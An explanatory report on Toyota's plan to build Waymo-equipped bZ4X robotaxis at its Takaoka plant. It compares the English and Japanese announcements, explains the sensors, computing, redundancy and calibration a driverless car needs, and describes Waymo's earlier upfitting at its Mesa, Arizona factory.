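# Installing the Waymo Driver in Toyota bZ4X robotaxis at the Takaoka plant

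## What did Toyota and Waymo announce in October 2026?

On 30 October 2026, the Japanese carmaker Toyota and the American self-driving company Waymo announced that Toyota will build robotaxis for Waymo at its Takaoka plant in Toyota City, Japan. A robotaxi is a car that carries paying passengers without a human driver. The Takaoka robotaxi is a version of the bZ4X, an electric crossover that Toyota already sells to the public. Until now, Waymo has bought vehicles from carmakers and added its self-driving hardware at a separate site. At Takaoka, the cars will be built and fitted with that hardware in the same plant. The companies plan to start operating the cars in Japan in 2027 and to take them to the United Kingdom and other markets in later years.

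### Waymo, Level 4 and two ways to equip a car

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. It develops the Waymo Driver, a self-driving system of sensors, computers and software, but does not make cars. It also runs a ride-hailing service in a growing number of American cities, where customers summon a driverless car with a phone app. In a September 2026 safety analysis, Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 270 million miles fully autonomously by the end of June.

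The Waymo Driver works at Level 4 on a scale from SAE, an engineering standards body, that runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (automated driving anywhere). A footnote in Toyota's *トヨタ自動車とWaymo、安全な交通社会とすべての人の移動の自由に向け、自動運転分野における協業を拡大* (2026), the Japanese text of the announcement, defines Level 4 as "high driving automation", in which the system does all of the driving under limited conditions. A typical condition is that the car stays within a mapped area of a city. Within those limits, nobody has to be ready to take the wheel, unlike with the driver-assistance features of ordinary new cars. Waymo has to prepare the system for each new place, so a car that drives itself in Phoenix is not necessarily ready for Japan.

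Waymo installs its self-driving system in cars built by other companies. The base vehicle is the car before the self-driving hardware goes in. The hardware kit consists of the sensors, computers, wiring, mounts and sensor-cleaning parts that turn it into a robotaxi. With upfitting, the base vehicle leaves the carmaker's plant and workers install the kit at another site, as Waymo does today at a plant in Mesa, Arizona. With factory installation, workers install the kit at the plant that builds the base vehicle, either on the main assembly line as the car moves past or at a station beside the line after the car has come off it. Press reports on the Toyota deal have tended to assume the main line.

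### The standard bZ4X

The bZ4X, which Toyota sells in North America as the "bZ", is a five-seat crossover about 4.7 metres long. *Waymo's Next Driverless Taxi Is A Factory-Built Toyota bZ* (Pappas, 2026) reports that the production model has one or two motors, a 74.7 kWh lithium-ion battery, and a range of up to 314 miles (505 km) on the European WLTP test or 252 miles (406 km) on the American EPA test. Range also varies by version and model year, so these figures are only a rough guide. Toyota has given no range for the robotaxi, whose sensors and computers will draw on the same battery.

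The robotaxi is based on the facelifted Japanese version of the car. Pappas describes sensors on the roof, bumpers, front fenders, tailgate and rear spoiler, and otherwise standard bodywork. Toyota has also added automatic doors, a power liftgate and ambient interior lighting. The automatic doors are useful because there is no driver to close one that a passenger leaves open. *Toyota Launches New bZ4X Touring BEV...* (Toyota, 2026) introduced a second version of the car with more luggage space, but the companies call the robotaxi a bZ4X, without the Touring name.

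### From the agreement of April 2025 to the release of October 2026

The two companies first made their talks public on 30 April 2025. In *Toyota and Waymo Outline Strategic Partnership to Advance Autonomous Driving Deployment*, Toyota (2025) described a preliminary agreement "to explore a collaboration" aimed at developing "a new autonomous vehicle platform". Tekedra Mawakana, Waymo's co-chief executive, said she looked forward to adding Toyota vehicles to Waymo's ride-hailing fleet, but the companies did not name a model, plant or date.

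The agreement also covered self-driving technology for privately owned Toyotas and named Toyota's software arm, Woven by Toyota, as "strategic enabler", which *Driving the Future of Autonomous Mobility Forward* (Woven by Toyota, 2025) calls "a key enabling role". Eighteen months later both strands were still exploratory, and the October announcement gives Woven by Toyota no part in building the robotaxi. Toyota separately plans to make passenger cars with a self-driving system from 2028. *Toyota, Waymo to Start Driverless Taxi Operations in Japan* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that this plan relies on artificial intelligence Toyota has developed itself.

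Waymo held a press event in Tokyo on 27 March 2026. Afterwards, *Will Tokyo Be Waymo’s First Toyota Market?*, in the industry newsletter Road to Autonomy, reported that Waymo and Toyota were developing a vehicle platform together. Waymo was by then a much larger customer than when Toyota began talking to it. It provided a little over a quarter of a million trips a week in April 2025, and Waymo (2026) reported more than half a million in its account of the Tokyo event.

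On 14 September 2026, Waymo announced that it would open a service to riders in Tokyo in 2027 with two Japanese partners, the taxi operator Nihon Kotsu and the taxi-app company GO. Nihon Kotsu's president says in Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* that his company's drivers had spent the past year helping the Waymo Driver adapt to the city's roads. This plan is separate from the Toyota deal, though several reporters later treated the two as one.

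The release of 30 October named a model, a plant and a year, which the 2025 agreement had not. It did not use the agreement's phrase "new autonomous vehicle platform", and the companies have not said whether the bZ4X is that platform. It may be, since people in the robotaxi business often use "platform" for any car model that carries a self-driving system. It may equally be a first step while the companies work on something more ambitious.

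### The English and Japanese wording

Toyota published the announcement in English, as *Toyota and Waymo Advance Autonomous Driving Collaboration...* (Toyota, 2026), and in Japanese on the same day. The two versions agree in outline but differ on several points that affect what the companies have promised.

| Subject | English release | Japanese release, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitle, on 2027 | The companies will "begin scaling fleet" in Japan | The bZ4X for Waymo's self-driving taxis will begin operating in Japan |
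| Main text, on 2027 | "initial operations to test and validate" the fleet | Initial operation, including testing and validation |
| The service | A milestone in "the expansion of" Japan's first fully autonomous service with high-volume, Japanese-built cars | A big step towards bringing about such a service |
| Work at Takaoka | "under one roof" | At the same plant |
| After Japan | The United Kingdom and other Waymo markets in "the following years" | The United Kingdom and other markets, one after another, over several years |

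The largest discrepancy is within the English release, where the subtitle mentions scaling a fleet in 2027 but the companies promise only to test and validate one in the main text. Scaling means adding cars to a system that already works, which testing and validation are meant to establish. Both could happen in the same year, with a few test cars in the spring and more in the autumn, but the main text deserves more weight because it is more specific and isn't just a subtitle. The Japanese release doesn't mention scaling a fleet in 2027. Waymo (2026) published nearly the same English text on its blog without the subtitle, so visitors read only about testing. The phrase about scaling remains in the page's hidden description, which search engines and social networks display.

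The English version describes operations "to test and validate", which makes testing their purpose. The Japanese version describes initial operation that "includes" testing, which leaves room for other activities, most obviously carrying passengers. Neither version commits the companies to carrying paying passengers in a bZ4X in 2027. Jiji Press went further than either when it reported that Toyota "will launch the first driverless taxis in Japan in 2027". The companies claim a first only for a service that uses mass-produced cars built in Japan.

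According to the English announcement, the "entire process" takes place under one roof, "from assembling the base vehicle to integrating Waymo's AV hardware" (AV stands for autonomous vehicle). Read literally, this rules out a separate building on the Takaoka site. The Japanese wording rules out only a different plant, and the English probably means the same, since "under one roof" is a common idiom for "in one place." Under either reading, the hardware could be installed on the main assembly line or at a side station, and the wording doesn't favor one over the other.

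Neither version makes clear whose employees will install the kit. Pappas wrote that Toyota will do it, which is a natural reading of the statement that Toyota "will build the vehicles", but Waymo could also send its own technicians to Takaoka. The process as the companies describe it also ends with the hardware. A robotaxi still needs its software, and somebody has to measure the exact position and angle of each sensor so that all the readings agree. That work could be done elsewhere, after the car leaves Takaoka with all its hardware installed.

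Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's other co-chief executive, said in both language versions of the announcement that, where Waymo operates, its system is "up to 20x safer than human drivers" for serious crash injuries. The figure matches Waymo's September analysis, which found 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or one twentieth as many. For all crashes that injured anyone, the reduction was 82%, or a factor of about five and a half, so the 20x figure applies only to serious crashes. The data come from five American cities (Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco). Testing in Japan will have to show how far the results carry over to a new car driving on the left-hand side of the road.

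### The assembly line and Tokyo in press reports

Neither Toyota nor Waymo wrote that the Waymo Driver would be installed directly on the assembly line, though some news articles reported it. TecStudio's *Waymo escolhe Toyota bZ4X como próximo robotáxi e muda forma de fabricar* (2026), a Brazilian article that credits the American technology site The Verge as its source, describes the sensors and computers being installed there like any other component. In Poland, iMagazine's *Toyota wpuszcza Waymo na taśmę produkcyjną* (2026) likewise describes Toyota integrating the system "directly on the production line" at Takaoka. This may turn out to be true, but it is a guess about the plant's layout. The location matters because every station on a moving line gets the same short interval for its work, and a job that takes longer has to be split up or moved off the line.

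TecStudio also quotes "the announcement" as saying that the new method can eliminate duplicated labour, custom brackets and secondary transport, and may reduce Waymo's costs. That sentence does not appear in Toyota's English or Japanese release or in Waymo's post. The reasoning is plausible, and the sentence may well have begun as a journalist's explanation that became a quotation in translation. Neither company promised in the announcement that Takaoka will save money.

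Toyota's English release mentions Tokyo only in the dateline, and neither Waymo's post nor the Japanese text names a launch city. TecStudio nevertheless reports that the bZ4X will enter service in Tokyo in 2027, and Herger (2026), in *Waymo and Toyota Announce Robotaxi Partnership*, writes that the first cars will reach "Tokyo's streets" by that year. According to News On Japan's *Toyota to Launch Self-Driving Taxis in 2027*, which draws on a report by the Nagoya broadcaster CBC Television, the companies have not yet decided where the cars will run and will consider the first service areas in the coming months.

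Tokyo is still the most likely guess. Waymo has already announced a service there for 2027, and the English release's reference to "the expansion of" Japan's first fully autonomous service would make sense if the Toyotas were to join it. But this is an inference from two separate announcements, and the CBC report is a reason not to treat it as settled. The second country is more certain, because both versions of the release name the United Kingdom. Jiji Press gave a practical reason for the choice, noting that Britain, like Japan, drives on the left, so right-hand-drive cars are the norm in both.

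### What the companies did not disclose

Toyota's two releases and Waymo's post don't give the number of cars. The English phrase "high-volume" translates a Japanese word for a mass-produced car. It refers to the quantity of bZ4Xs Toyota makes, not to the number of robotaxis that will come out of Takaoka.

Toyota and Waymo also gave no price for the base vehicle, the hardware kit or the finished robotaxi, and no date for the start of production. The 2027 date is for the first operations in Japan. Some cars must exist by then, but carmakers commonly build test vehicles in small batches before regular production begins. The first bZ4X robotaxis could therefore appear on Japanese roads well before Takaoka is producing them at a steady rate.

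The companies also did not say which generation of the Waymo Driver the car will carry. Waymo has redesigned its sensors and computers several times, and the choice affects both the cost of the kit and the work of installing it. The name "Waymo Driver" appears once in the English text, in Dolgov's remarks, without a generation number.

It is also unclear who will pay for the tooling and who will own the cars. Takaoka will need fixtures, lifting gear and test equipment for the extra work. If Toyota pays for these, it will presumably want to recover the sum in the price of each car, while Waymo would take on the risk that orders fall short if it paid instead. The releases describe the cars as vehicles for Waymo's ride-hailing service, which establishes who runs the service but not who owns the cars. Waymo might buy them outright, or a leasing company or a local fleet operator might hold them.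 Jiji Press wrote that Toyota plans "to market these vehicles in Britain", which sounds like a sale, but the phrase is the news agency's and doesn't identify a buyer.

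## What has to be built into a car before the Waymo Driver can drive it?

Waymo's outline of its safety framework (2020) divides the hardware of a self-driving car into four subsystems: the vehicle, the systems that steer and drive it, the sensors, and the computers that run the software. Waymo's hardware kit covers the sensors and computers, and the carmaker has to supply the rest. A standard bZ4X would not be enough, because Toyota designed its steering, brakes and doors for a human driver.

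### Cameras, lidar, radar and microphones

Cameras record colour and fine detail, so the Waymo Driver depends on them to tell a red light from a green one and to read signs. Darkness and glare degrade the picture, and mud or a raindrop on the lens can hide part of the view. Cameras also don't measure distance directly. Software can estimate it from the apparent size of a familiar object or from how things shift between images, but the estimate becomes less accurate with range. The current sixth-generation kit uses a 17-megapixel imager, and Waymo (2026) reports that its cameras can pick out detail in deep shadow while headlights shine straight at them.

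Lidar measures distances by sending out laser pulses and timing their reflections. A pulse takes about two thirds of a microsecond to reach an object 100 metres away and come back. Many of these measurements together make up a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture of the surroundings that is as good at night as during the day. But lidar can't show the colour of a traffic light, and rain, snow and road spray scatter some of the pulses. Very reflective signs can also distort the point cloud around them. Waymo says that it changed the sixth-generation lidar to deal better with both spray and signs. Some of the units are short-range lidars that cover the same areas as the cameras, so the software can attach an accurate distance to objects in the images. This matters most near the car, where a cyclist may pass within a metre of a door.

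Radar uses radio waves, which pass through rain, snow and fog much better than light does. It measures distance, and it also measures speed directly, because waves that bounce off an approaching object return at a slightly higher frequency. But because radar waves are thousands of times longer than light waves, a unit small enough for a car can't separate neighbouring objects as finely as lidar can. Waymo uses imaging radar, which gives a more detailed picture than the radar used for ordinary adaptive cruise control. In heavy snow, it may detect a vehicle ahead when the other sensors show mostly snowflakes.

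The microphones, which Waymo calls external audio receivers, pick up sirens and the warning sounds of railway crossings. Several sit around the dome on the roof, and software can work out where a siren is from the slight differences in when its sound reaches each one. The microphones can detect an ambulance behind a building before any other sensor has a line of sight to it. Wind noise is their main problem, particularly at high speed. They also can't detect an ambulance that has its siren off, so the cameras have to find it by its flashing lights.

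Waymo describes these overlapping sensors as redundancy, which is fair for detecting objects. If dirt blocks a camera, lidar and radar can still detect the car in front. But they can't do everything a camera does. If all the cameras facing a junction were blocked, the car could still locate other vehicles but couldn't detect whether the light was red. The safety design therefore includes keeping the lenses clean and pointing more than one camera in the important directions.

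### From 40 sensors to 23

When it introduced the sixth-generation kit, Waymo (2024) gave it 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views that reach up to 500 metres. The fifth generation, which Waymo fitted to the Jaguar I-Pace, an electric crossover, had far more cameras. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* sets the two side by side:

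| Sensor | Fifth generation | Sixth generation |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
| Total, without microphones | 40 | 23 |

The fifth-generation radar count in the table is an inference. Highways News reports a 42% cut in the total number of sensors, and six is the radar count that gives that percentage.

Nearly all of the reduction is in cameras, and better imagers explain most of it. If all thirteen cameras use the 17-megapixel imager, they record a total of 221 megapixels, about as many as 28 eight-megapixel cameras would. Waymo also moved some of the image processing from separate components into its own chips. Each camera removed means one less mount, cable, means of cleaning and calibration, so the change affects installation labour as well as the price of parts.

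Having fewer cameras also means each one covers more of the view, so a single failure leaves a larger gap. Waymo says it kept the redundancy needed for safety. Its best evidence is that it began running sixth-generation cars without a human driver in February 2026, starting with the Ojai, a minivan built by the Chinese carmaker Zeekr.

### The computers and the custom chip

The car carries the computers that process this data, and the Waymo Driver doesn't rely on a remote data centre for moment-to-moment driving. In Waymo's early cars, the computers filled the trunk. For the I-Pace, Waymo shrank them enough to fit under the trunk floor, which left room for luggage or a folding wheelchair (Waymo, 2020).

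Waymo first described the computers in detail in August 2026. Its *A look under our trunk* (2026) reports that computing power grew twentyfold in eight years and describes an ASIC, a chip made for a narrow set of tasks, that the company designed for its own cars. The chip works on the raw data from the cameras, lidars and radars. For instance, it combines successive camera frames to make night-time images less grainy. Neural networks then turn the data from each type of sensor into a compact numerical description, and another network merges these descriptions into one. According to ServeTheHome's *Waymo Sensor Fusion Processor at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on Waymo's talk at a chip conference, the company measures the chip's performance by the delay between the first pixel coming in and the finished description going out.

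The Next Web's *Waymo built its own robotaxi chip and published its supplier list* calls the chip "a front end" for the driving system and notes that Nvidia and AMD, which make general-purpose processors, still supply Waymo. The chip does not determine when the car brakes or changes lanes. Headlines that set it against Nvidia's complete driving computers therefore compared one component with a whole system.

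Published figures for the chip's speed disagree. Waymo claims more than 1,000 trillion operations a second for its custom chips together, and SiliconANGLE's *Waymo details the custom chip in its autonomous driving system* (2026) reports that each computer has two of them, which would be more than 500 trillion per chip. ServeTheHome gives 160 trillion per chip. Chip designers count operations in different ways, for example by using less precise numbers, and this may account for the gap. ServeTheHome's reporter was also writing during a fast talk and warned of mistakes. Waymo's engineers argued in the same talk that raw operation counts matter less than how much work a chip completes in practice, which is a good reason not to rely on either figure.

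Waymo has also changed how the car handles a computer failure. On the I-Pace, Waymo says, a secondary computer runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if it detects that the main one has failed. In the newer design, two halves of the computer normally share the work, and either takes over if the other has a fault. This makes better use of expensive hardware, since neither half is reserved for emergencies, but a fault removes computing power the car was using. Waymo doesn't say whether the car would then finish its trip or pull over.

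### Power, cooling, wiring and cleaning

The computer has to fit in a trunk and run off the car's battery, according to Semafor's *Waymo builds custom chip for robotaxi fleet* (2026). Each custom chip is designed to use less than 75 watts, but the other processors and the sensors also need power, and Waymo has not given a total. If the whole kit drew 1 kilowatt, an illustrative figure, it would use 16 kilowatt-hours in a sixteen-hour working day. That is a little over a fifth of the standard bZ4X's 74.7 kWh battery, on top of the energy used for driving.

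Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat. Waymo connects the computer to the car's liquid cooling system, and ServeTheHome reports that the liquid can be at 60°C when a car has been standing in the Phoenix summer sun. Data centres normally use much cooler liquid. The carmaker has to design pipes that reach the trunk and a cooling system with enough spare capacity for a computer that Toyota never planned for in the family version of the car.

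Sensor data also needs its own cables, because the classic CAN network that links the control units in most cars carries at most 1 megabit a second. A single 17-megapixel camera produces about 2 gigabits a second, assuming 12 bits per pixel and ten frames a second. The custom chip takes camera, lidar and radar data through MIPI, a type of connection common in phones, while some of the lidar and radar data goes to the main processors over Ethernet instead. The 23 sensors and the microphones also need power, so a lot of cable has to run between the trunk and the roof and corners of the car.

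The car also needs fluid, pumps and hoses to clean several of the sensors. The fifth-generation kit already had wipers and nozzles to remove rain, dirt and bird droppings. The sixth generation has protective measures for every sensor, because a robotaxi may spend many hours outdoors with nobody around to wipe a lens. Waymo can adapt some of these parts to the location, such as the cleaning equipment for cars in cold climates, so a bZ4X for Sapporo might need a different kit from one for Tokyo, though neither Waymo nor Toyota has discussed this.

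### What the carmaker has to supply

The base vehicle has to accept electronic commands for steering, braking and acceleration, because the computers can't turn a steering wheel or press a pedal. Many new cars already do this to a limited extent. Lane-keeping assistance turns the wheels with an electric motor, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes without the driver pressing the pedal. But carmakers design these features for a driver who can take over if one fails. At Level 4 nobody takes over, so each of these functions needs a backup inside the car.

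Waymo lists the backup systems on the I-Pace. The steering has a second motor, with independent controllers and separate power supplies. A second braking system can stop the car by itself. Independent collision-avoidance systems monitor the road ahead and behind, and can slow or stop the car if the main system doesn't respond. The power supply also has backups.

The Hyundai Ioniq 5, an electric crossover about the same size as the bZ4X, is the best comparison for a car that the carmaker prepares from the start. Waymo announced that Hyundai would deliver the cars with "specific autonomous-ready modifications like redundant hardware and power doors". Dnistran (2024) reports in *The Hyundai Ioniq 5 Will Join Waymo’s Driverless Taxi Fleet* that Hyundai makes these changes first, and that the Waymo kit goes in after the car has left the assembly line. Waymo now calls such base vehicles "Waymo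 Driver ready".

The bZ4X needs automatic doors chiefly so that it can shut a door a passenger leaves open. Without them, the car could be held up until a passer-by or a Waymo employee closed the door. Hyundai's deal with Waymo includes power doors as part of preparing the car for self-driving. Toyota presents the bZ4X's automatic doors and power liftgate as comfort and accessibility features, and they do also help passengers with heavy bags. Each door motor requires other parts, such as a powered latch and some way of detecting a hand in the gap.

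The October announcement doesn't mention backup brakes, steering or power for the bZ4X. The car will very likely have them, given what Waymo has required of other vehicles, but nobody outside the two companies knows how Toyota will provide them or how much the robotaxi will differ mechanically from the car it is based on.

### What happens when the main brakes fail

If the main braking system fails in an ordinary car, the driver can feel that something is wrong with the pedal and press harder. Hydraulic fluid usually connects the pedal to the brakes, so a hard push can still slow the car without power assistance. A robotaxi has no driver to provide this backup.

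Electronics have to detect the fault instead. Typically, a controller checks whether the measured brake pressure matches the braking it requested, or detects that the main unit has stopped responding. The second braking system then has to act at once. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres per second, so a half-second handover would add about 7 metres to the stopping distance. Let's Talk Self-Driving's *Waymo’s Backup Systems*, an older guide for the public, explains that either braking system can bring the vehicle to a safe stop if the other fails.

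A backup braking system can take over only if it still has electricity. If both braking systems drew on the same supply, one blown fuse could disable them together. Waymo's cars therefore have independent power sources for the critical driving systems.

Once the second brakes have taken over, the car must also stop somewhere safe, because halting in the middle of a tunnel could cause a crash. Let's Talk Self-Driving says that the response to a fault depends on the type of road and the traffic. On a quiet street the car might pull over immediately, while on a motorway it might continue slowly to an exit. But the car no longer has backup brakes, which is a good reason to end the trip soon.

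Adding the second braking system to a finished car would be much harder than bolting a lidar to its roof. The system needs its own controller and its own source of brake pressure, connected to the same wheels. Its wiring should follow a separate route so that damage in one place can't cut both sets of cables. The car's software must control which system is in charge, or the two could work against each other. The added hardware needs space that the carmaker has already filled, and the system interacts with the anti-lock brakes and stability control, so the brakes would need testing again from the beginning.

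Waymo's former trucking business shows how much work this can be. Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine, reported that Waymo had identified more than 1,500 new requirements for a self-driving truck and that Daimler's engineers were building them in while they developed the vehicle. For example, they gave the brakes a primary and a secondary electronic control unit and took the same approach to the steering. Trucks use air brakes and weigh many times as much as a bZ4X, so the number of requirements won't carry over to Toyota, but the reason for involving the carmaker early still applies.

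### Calibration

Calibration measures where each installed sensor is and which way it points. It produces six numbers per sensor, three for position and three for angle.

Small errors in a sensor's angle matter because their effect grows with distance. If a sensor points one degree to the left of where the software assumes, an object 100 metres away will appear about 1.7 metres (100 × tan 1°) to the side of its true position. That is roughly the width of a small car, and enough to make a cyclist at the edge of the road appear to be in the robotaxi's lane. At 500 metres the error is almost 9 metres. An error in the sensor's position matters less, because a sensor mounted one centimetre too far to the left misplaces everything by one centimetre at any distance.

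A second problem arises when sensors disagree. If a lidar is aimed correctly but a camera is off by one degree, the two would place a cyclist 100 metres away in positions 1.7 metres apart. The software might then register two cyclists, or match the rider's image with the distance of a parked van behind them. Even at 5 metres the error is about 9 centimetres, and Waymo says driving near pedestrians and car doors that are opening requires distances accurate to within centimetres.

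Careful assembly alone won't give the precision required. To keep the position error below 10 centimetres at 100 metres, the software needs each sensor's angle to within about 0.06 degrees. A gap of 0.2 millimetres under one end of a 20-centimetre-wide bracket would tilt the sensor by that much, and body panels and bolts commonly vary by more. The usual solution is to accept small differences between cars and measure them. A technician places the finished car in front of targets at known positions, and software compares those positions with the ones each sensor reports. The car then stores the corrections. This measurement needs space, fixed targets and a few undisturbed minutes.

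The sensors' clocks also have to be synchronized. When a robotaxi is moving at 50 km/h, two sensors whose readings are a hundredth of a second apart will place a parked car in positions 14 centimetres apart, even if the sensors' angles are perfect.

### The sensors on the bZ4X

Toyota's pictures show a white bZ4X with Waymo lettering and equipment all around the body. Pappas lists the equipment's positions, from the roof to the rear spoiler, but doesn't identify the individual sensors or say how many there are. A sensor on the roof has the longest view over other traffic, and sensors low on the corners can cover the areas beside the bumpers that the bodywork hides from the roof. Waymo has to arrange the sensors and their housings so that none blocks another, which is one reason it can't simply copy one model's layout onto the next.

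It looks hard to keep sensors calibrated at the rear of the car. A motor will open and close this bZ4X's tailgate, perhaps dozens of times a day, and a rear spoiler is normally part of the tailgate and moves with it. Any sensor there must return to almost exactly the same position each time the tailgate shuts, and its cables must bend at the hinge for years without breaking. On a bumper, a light knock in a car park can shift a sensor without leaving much of a mark. Waymo may have solved these problems with stiff mounts, or with software that rechecks the sensors' angles as the car drives, but the photographs can't show that.

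The bZ4X will most likely carry Waymo's sixth-generation kit, though neither company has confirmed this. Waymo is putting that kit into its new vehicles, and Dnistran reported that the Ioniq 5 and the Zeekr minivan share the same sensors. The fifth-generation kit is used on the I-Pace, which Jaguar no longer makes. The main reason for doubt is that Waymo has time to introduce a successor. It took about eighteen months to go from presenting the sixth generation to running it without a driver, and the Toyotas are due to spread to other countries over several years from 2027. Even a sixth-generation bZ4X may not have exactly 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, because Waymo says it rearranges the sensors to suit each vehicle.

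## How has Waymo turned carmakers' vehicles into robotaxis until now?

All the robotaxis Waymo runs today were upfitted, meaning that their hardware kits were installed at a separate site after the carmaker built the vehicles. Over the years, Waymo has persuaded carmakers to do more of the preparation themselves, which leaves less work for that site. Installing the kit at the Takaoka plant would remove the need for a separate site.

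### From Detroit to Arizona

Waymo unveiled a self-driving version of the Chrysler Pacifica, a family minivan, in December 2016. John Krafcik, then its chief executive, gave the details in a speech in Detroit a few weeks later. According to Fortune (2017), the biggest news in the speech was that Waymo was making all the hardware for its self-driving system, including the sensors. That decision partly explains why upfitting suited the company. Waymo expected to keep redesigning its hardware, and a carmaker has little reason to rearrange an assembly line for a customer with small orders and changing parts.

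In 2019 Waymo opened a small plant in Detroit with Magna, a Canadian company that makes car parts and builds whole cars under contract. Forbes, which filmed inside the plant's successor in May 2025, reported that the Detroit site closed at the end of 2024. Waymo had retired its Pacificas in 2023, according to a news report that TechYes reposted, and the electric Jaguar I-PACE had become its main vehicle.

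According to the same report, Waymo once projected a fleet of 20,000 I-PACEs. In May 2025 it had about 1,500 robotaxis and planned to finish a little over 2,000 more, for a total of about 3,500, less than a fifth of the projection. The Detroit plant may have had nothing to do with the shortfall, since Waymo also had to prepare its system for each new city and find riders there. But the shortfall is a reason to treat later production figures as plans until the cars are built.

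### One I-PACE on its way through Mesa

The replacement plant opened in October 2024 in Mesa, Arizona, about 20 minutes' drive from Phoenix's airport. Waymo again runs it with Magna. Nobody has published a full record of one car's progress through the plant, but the Forbes film, interviews with the plant's managers and Waymo's own description show the main steps. Waymo doesn't publish the plant's defect rates, so the risks described at each step are mostly those common to this kind of work.

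Before a car is built, Waymo and the carmaker agree on what the carmaker will do differently. For the I-PACE, this included openings in the body panels for sensors and a mounting plate on the roof. "Every vehicle comes in with those cutouts done in advance," Amanda York, the Mesa factory's program manager, told Forbes, as quoted in Karmactive's *Waymo’s Arizona Factory to Produce Tens of Thousands of Robotaxis Annually* (2025). Cutting a finished body panel in Mesa would take longer and leave a raw edge, which on steel has to be sealed against rust. But the openings fix the sensors' positions months ahead, so if Waymo later wants to move a sensor, the cars already supplied will have holes in the wrong places. Magna worked on both the conversion in Mesa and the original I-PACE, which it built for Jaguar in Graz, Austria. This presumably made the changes easier to agree on.

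The car then travels from Austria to Arizona with plastic covers over its openings. The journey exposes it to dents, moisture and delays without improving it. Shipping also affects how the car is built, because vehicles that roll on and off ships and trucks normally travel with their bumpers and trim fitted, even if workers will remove them on arrival.

Karmactive reported that more than 2,000 I-PACEs stood behind the factory in May 2025, after Jaguar had dropped the model. Waymo took its last delivery early that year and planned to work through the cars until the end of 2026, so some could have sat in the desert for well over a year before work on them began. Parked cars need care because their batteries have to stay within a safe range of charge, their tyres can develop flat spots, and heat and sunlight can damage rubber seals.

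Once a car is inside the building, workers first remove the plastic covers, bumpers and other exterior parts that the carmaker installed, according to Forbes. This may break plastic clips or scratch the paint. Forgetting to plug a connector back in is worse, because the car can look perfect and still have a dead parking sensor. The plant also has to store the removed parts and put them back on later.

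Workers next install an electrical wiring harness, the computers, the sensors at each corner of the car and a roof unit that Waymo calls the "top hat", which holds the main lidar, several cameras and microphones. Laying the harness early makes sense because nearly everything else plugs into it and much of it runs behind panels. Mistakes in the harness can also stay hidden longest. A cable trapped under a bracket may work at first and fail after months of vibration. Similarly, a badly sealed hole in the roof may not leak until the first heavy rain.

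In May 2025, dozens of people did this work by hand on a single production line without conveyor belts. This is slow, but workers can spend another half hour on a car that has a problem. On a carmaker's moving line, that delay would hold up hundreds of other cars.

The sensors have to be calibrated after the bumpers are back on, because refitting a bumper can move the sensors attached to it. Waymo hasn't described how it measures the sensors' positions and angles at Mesa. If a reading is too far off for software to correct, someone has to find the loose or bent mount, and the bumper may have to come off again.

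The last step at the plant is commissioning, the checks and software setup that a finished robotaxi goes through before it carries riders. Waymo's *Scaling our fleet through U.S. manufacturing*, the company's May 2025 account of the plant, mentions new end-of-line procedures that "significantly reduce the time and cost" of this stage, but gives no figures. A fault found here is more expensive than one found at an earlier station, because workers have to take apart finished work to reach it.

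A car for the Phoenix fleet can then drive itself out of the plant and pick up a passenger less than 30 minutes later. Cars for other cities travel by truck to a local depot and can enter service within hours of arriving. They probably need the extra hours for charging and for checks that nothing shifted on the truck. The 30 minutes emphasized in press coverage start when the car leaves the factory, so they exclude installation, calibration, commissioning and any wait in the car park. The figure is good evidence that a car leaving Mesa needs almost no further work.

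### How many cars Mesa can produce

The plant covers 239,000 square feet (about 22,200 square metres). Waymo describes it as a "multi-million dollar investment" that created hundreds of jobs, and says it will be able to build tens of thousands of robotaxis a year at full capacity. In May 2025 it was far below that level; Karmactive gives the production target at the time as about six cars a shift.

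Six cars a shift, with one shift a day and 250 working days, would come to 1,500 cars a year. This fits Waymo's plan to build just over 2,000 I-PACEs by the end of 2026, which works out at about 1,200 a year. (Karmactive describes the plan as 2,000 conversions plus another 2,000 vehicles, but Waymo's post has only one batch of 2,000, which must be largely the cars that were standing behind the factory.)

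Building tens of thousands of cars a year would require a much faster pace. Even 20,000 a year means 80 per working day, or one every 12 minutes over two eight-hour shifts, compared with one every 80 minutes at the 2025 target. Waymo could reach that pace by running several manual lines side by side, dividing the job among many more stations, or using machines. It hasn't given a date, but Kent Yiu, Waymo's head of vehicle manufacturing, told Forbes that the figure of tens of thousands came from the company's "five-year projection", so Mesa might not need to reach it until about 2030.

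A year later, the plant was still scaling up. In *Same Driver, new vehicle* (May 2026), Waymo wrote that it was "meaningfully scaling" production "toward a capacity of tens of thousands of units per year". In its 2025 post, Waymo had promised an automated assembly line "over time". The 2026 post doesn't mention one, and there is no public evidence that the line is running.

Waymo doesn't publish the Mesa factory's output, so outsiders have tried to estimate it from the car park. A member of a Waymo discussion group on Reddit photographs the lot from the air every month and counts the vehicles. Electrek's *Waymo has nearly 1,000 robotaxis waiting at its Arizona factory* (2026) reports that the August count was 953 Ojai minivans, 684 with sensors fitted and 269 still waiting for them. There were also 12 Hyundai Ioniq 5s, the first finished ones to appear there. The same photographer had counted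 about 500 Ojais in early June, according to *953 Waymo Ojai robotaxis counted at Arizona factory, 684 ready to deploy* (Alvarez, 2026).

These numbers are counts of cars parked on a particular day, not of cars the plant makes. A parking lot can fill up because the factory is fast or because nobody is collecting the finished cars. Import records help a little. AutoTechInsight's *Waymo imports more than 3,200 Zeekr-built Ojai robo-taxis...* reports, citing Forbes, that Waymo had brought more than 3,200 Ojais into the United States by August, over 2,600 of them in 2026. Over about eight months, that is roughly 325 a month, or about 15 per working day. If Mesa converted them as fast as they arrived, it was converting about 3,900 cars a year, around two and a half times the 2025 target.

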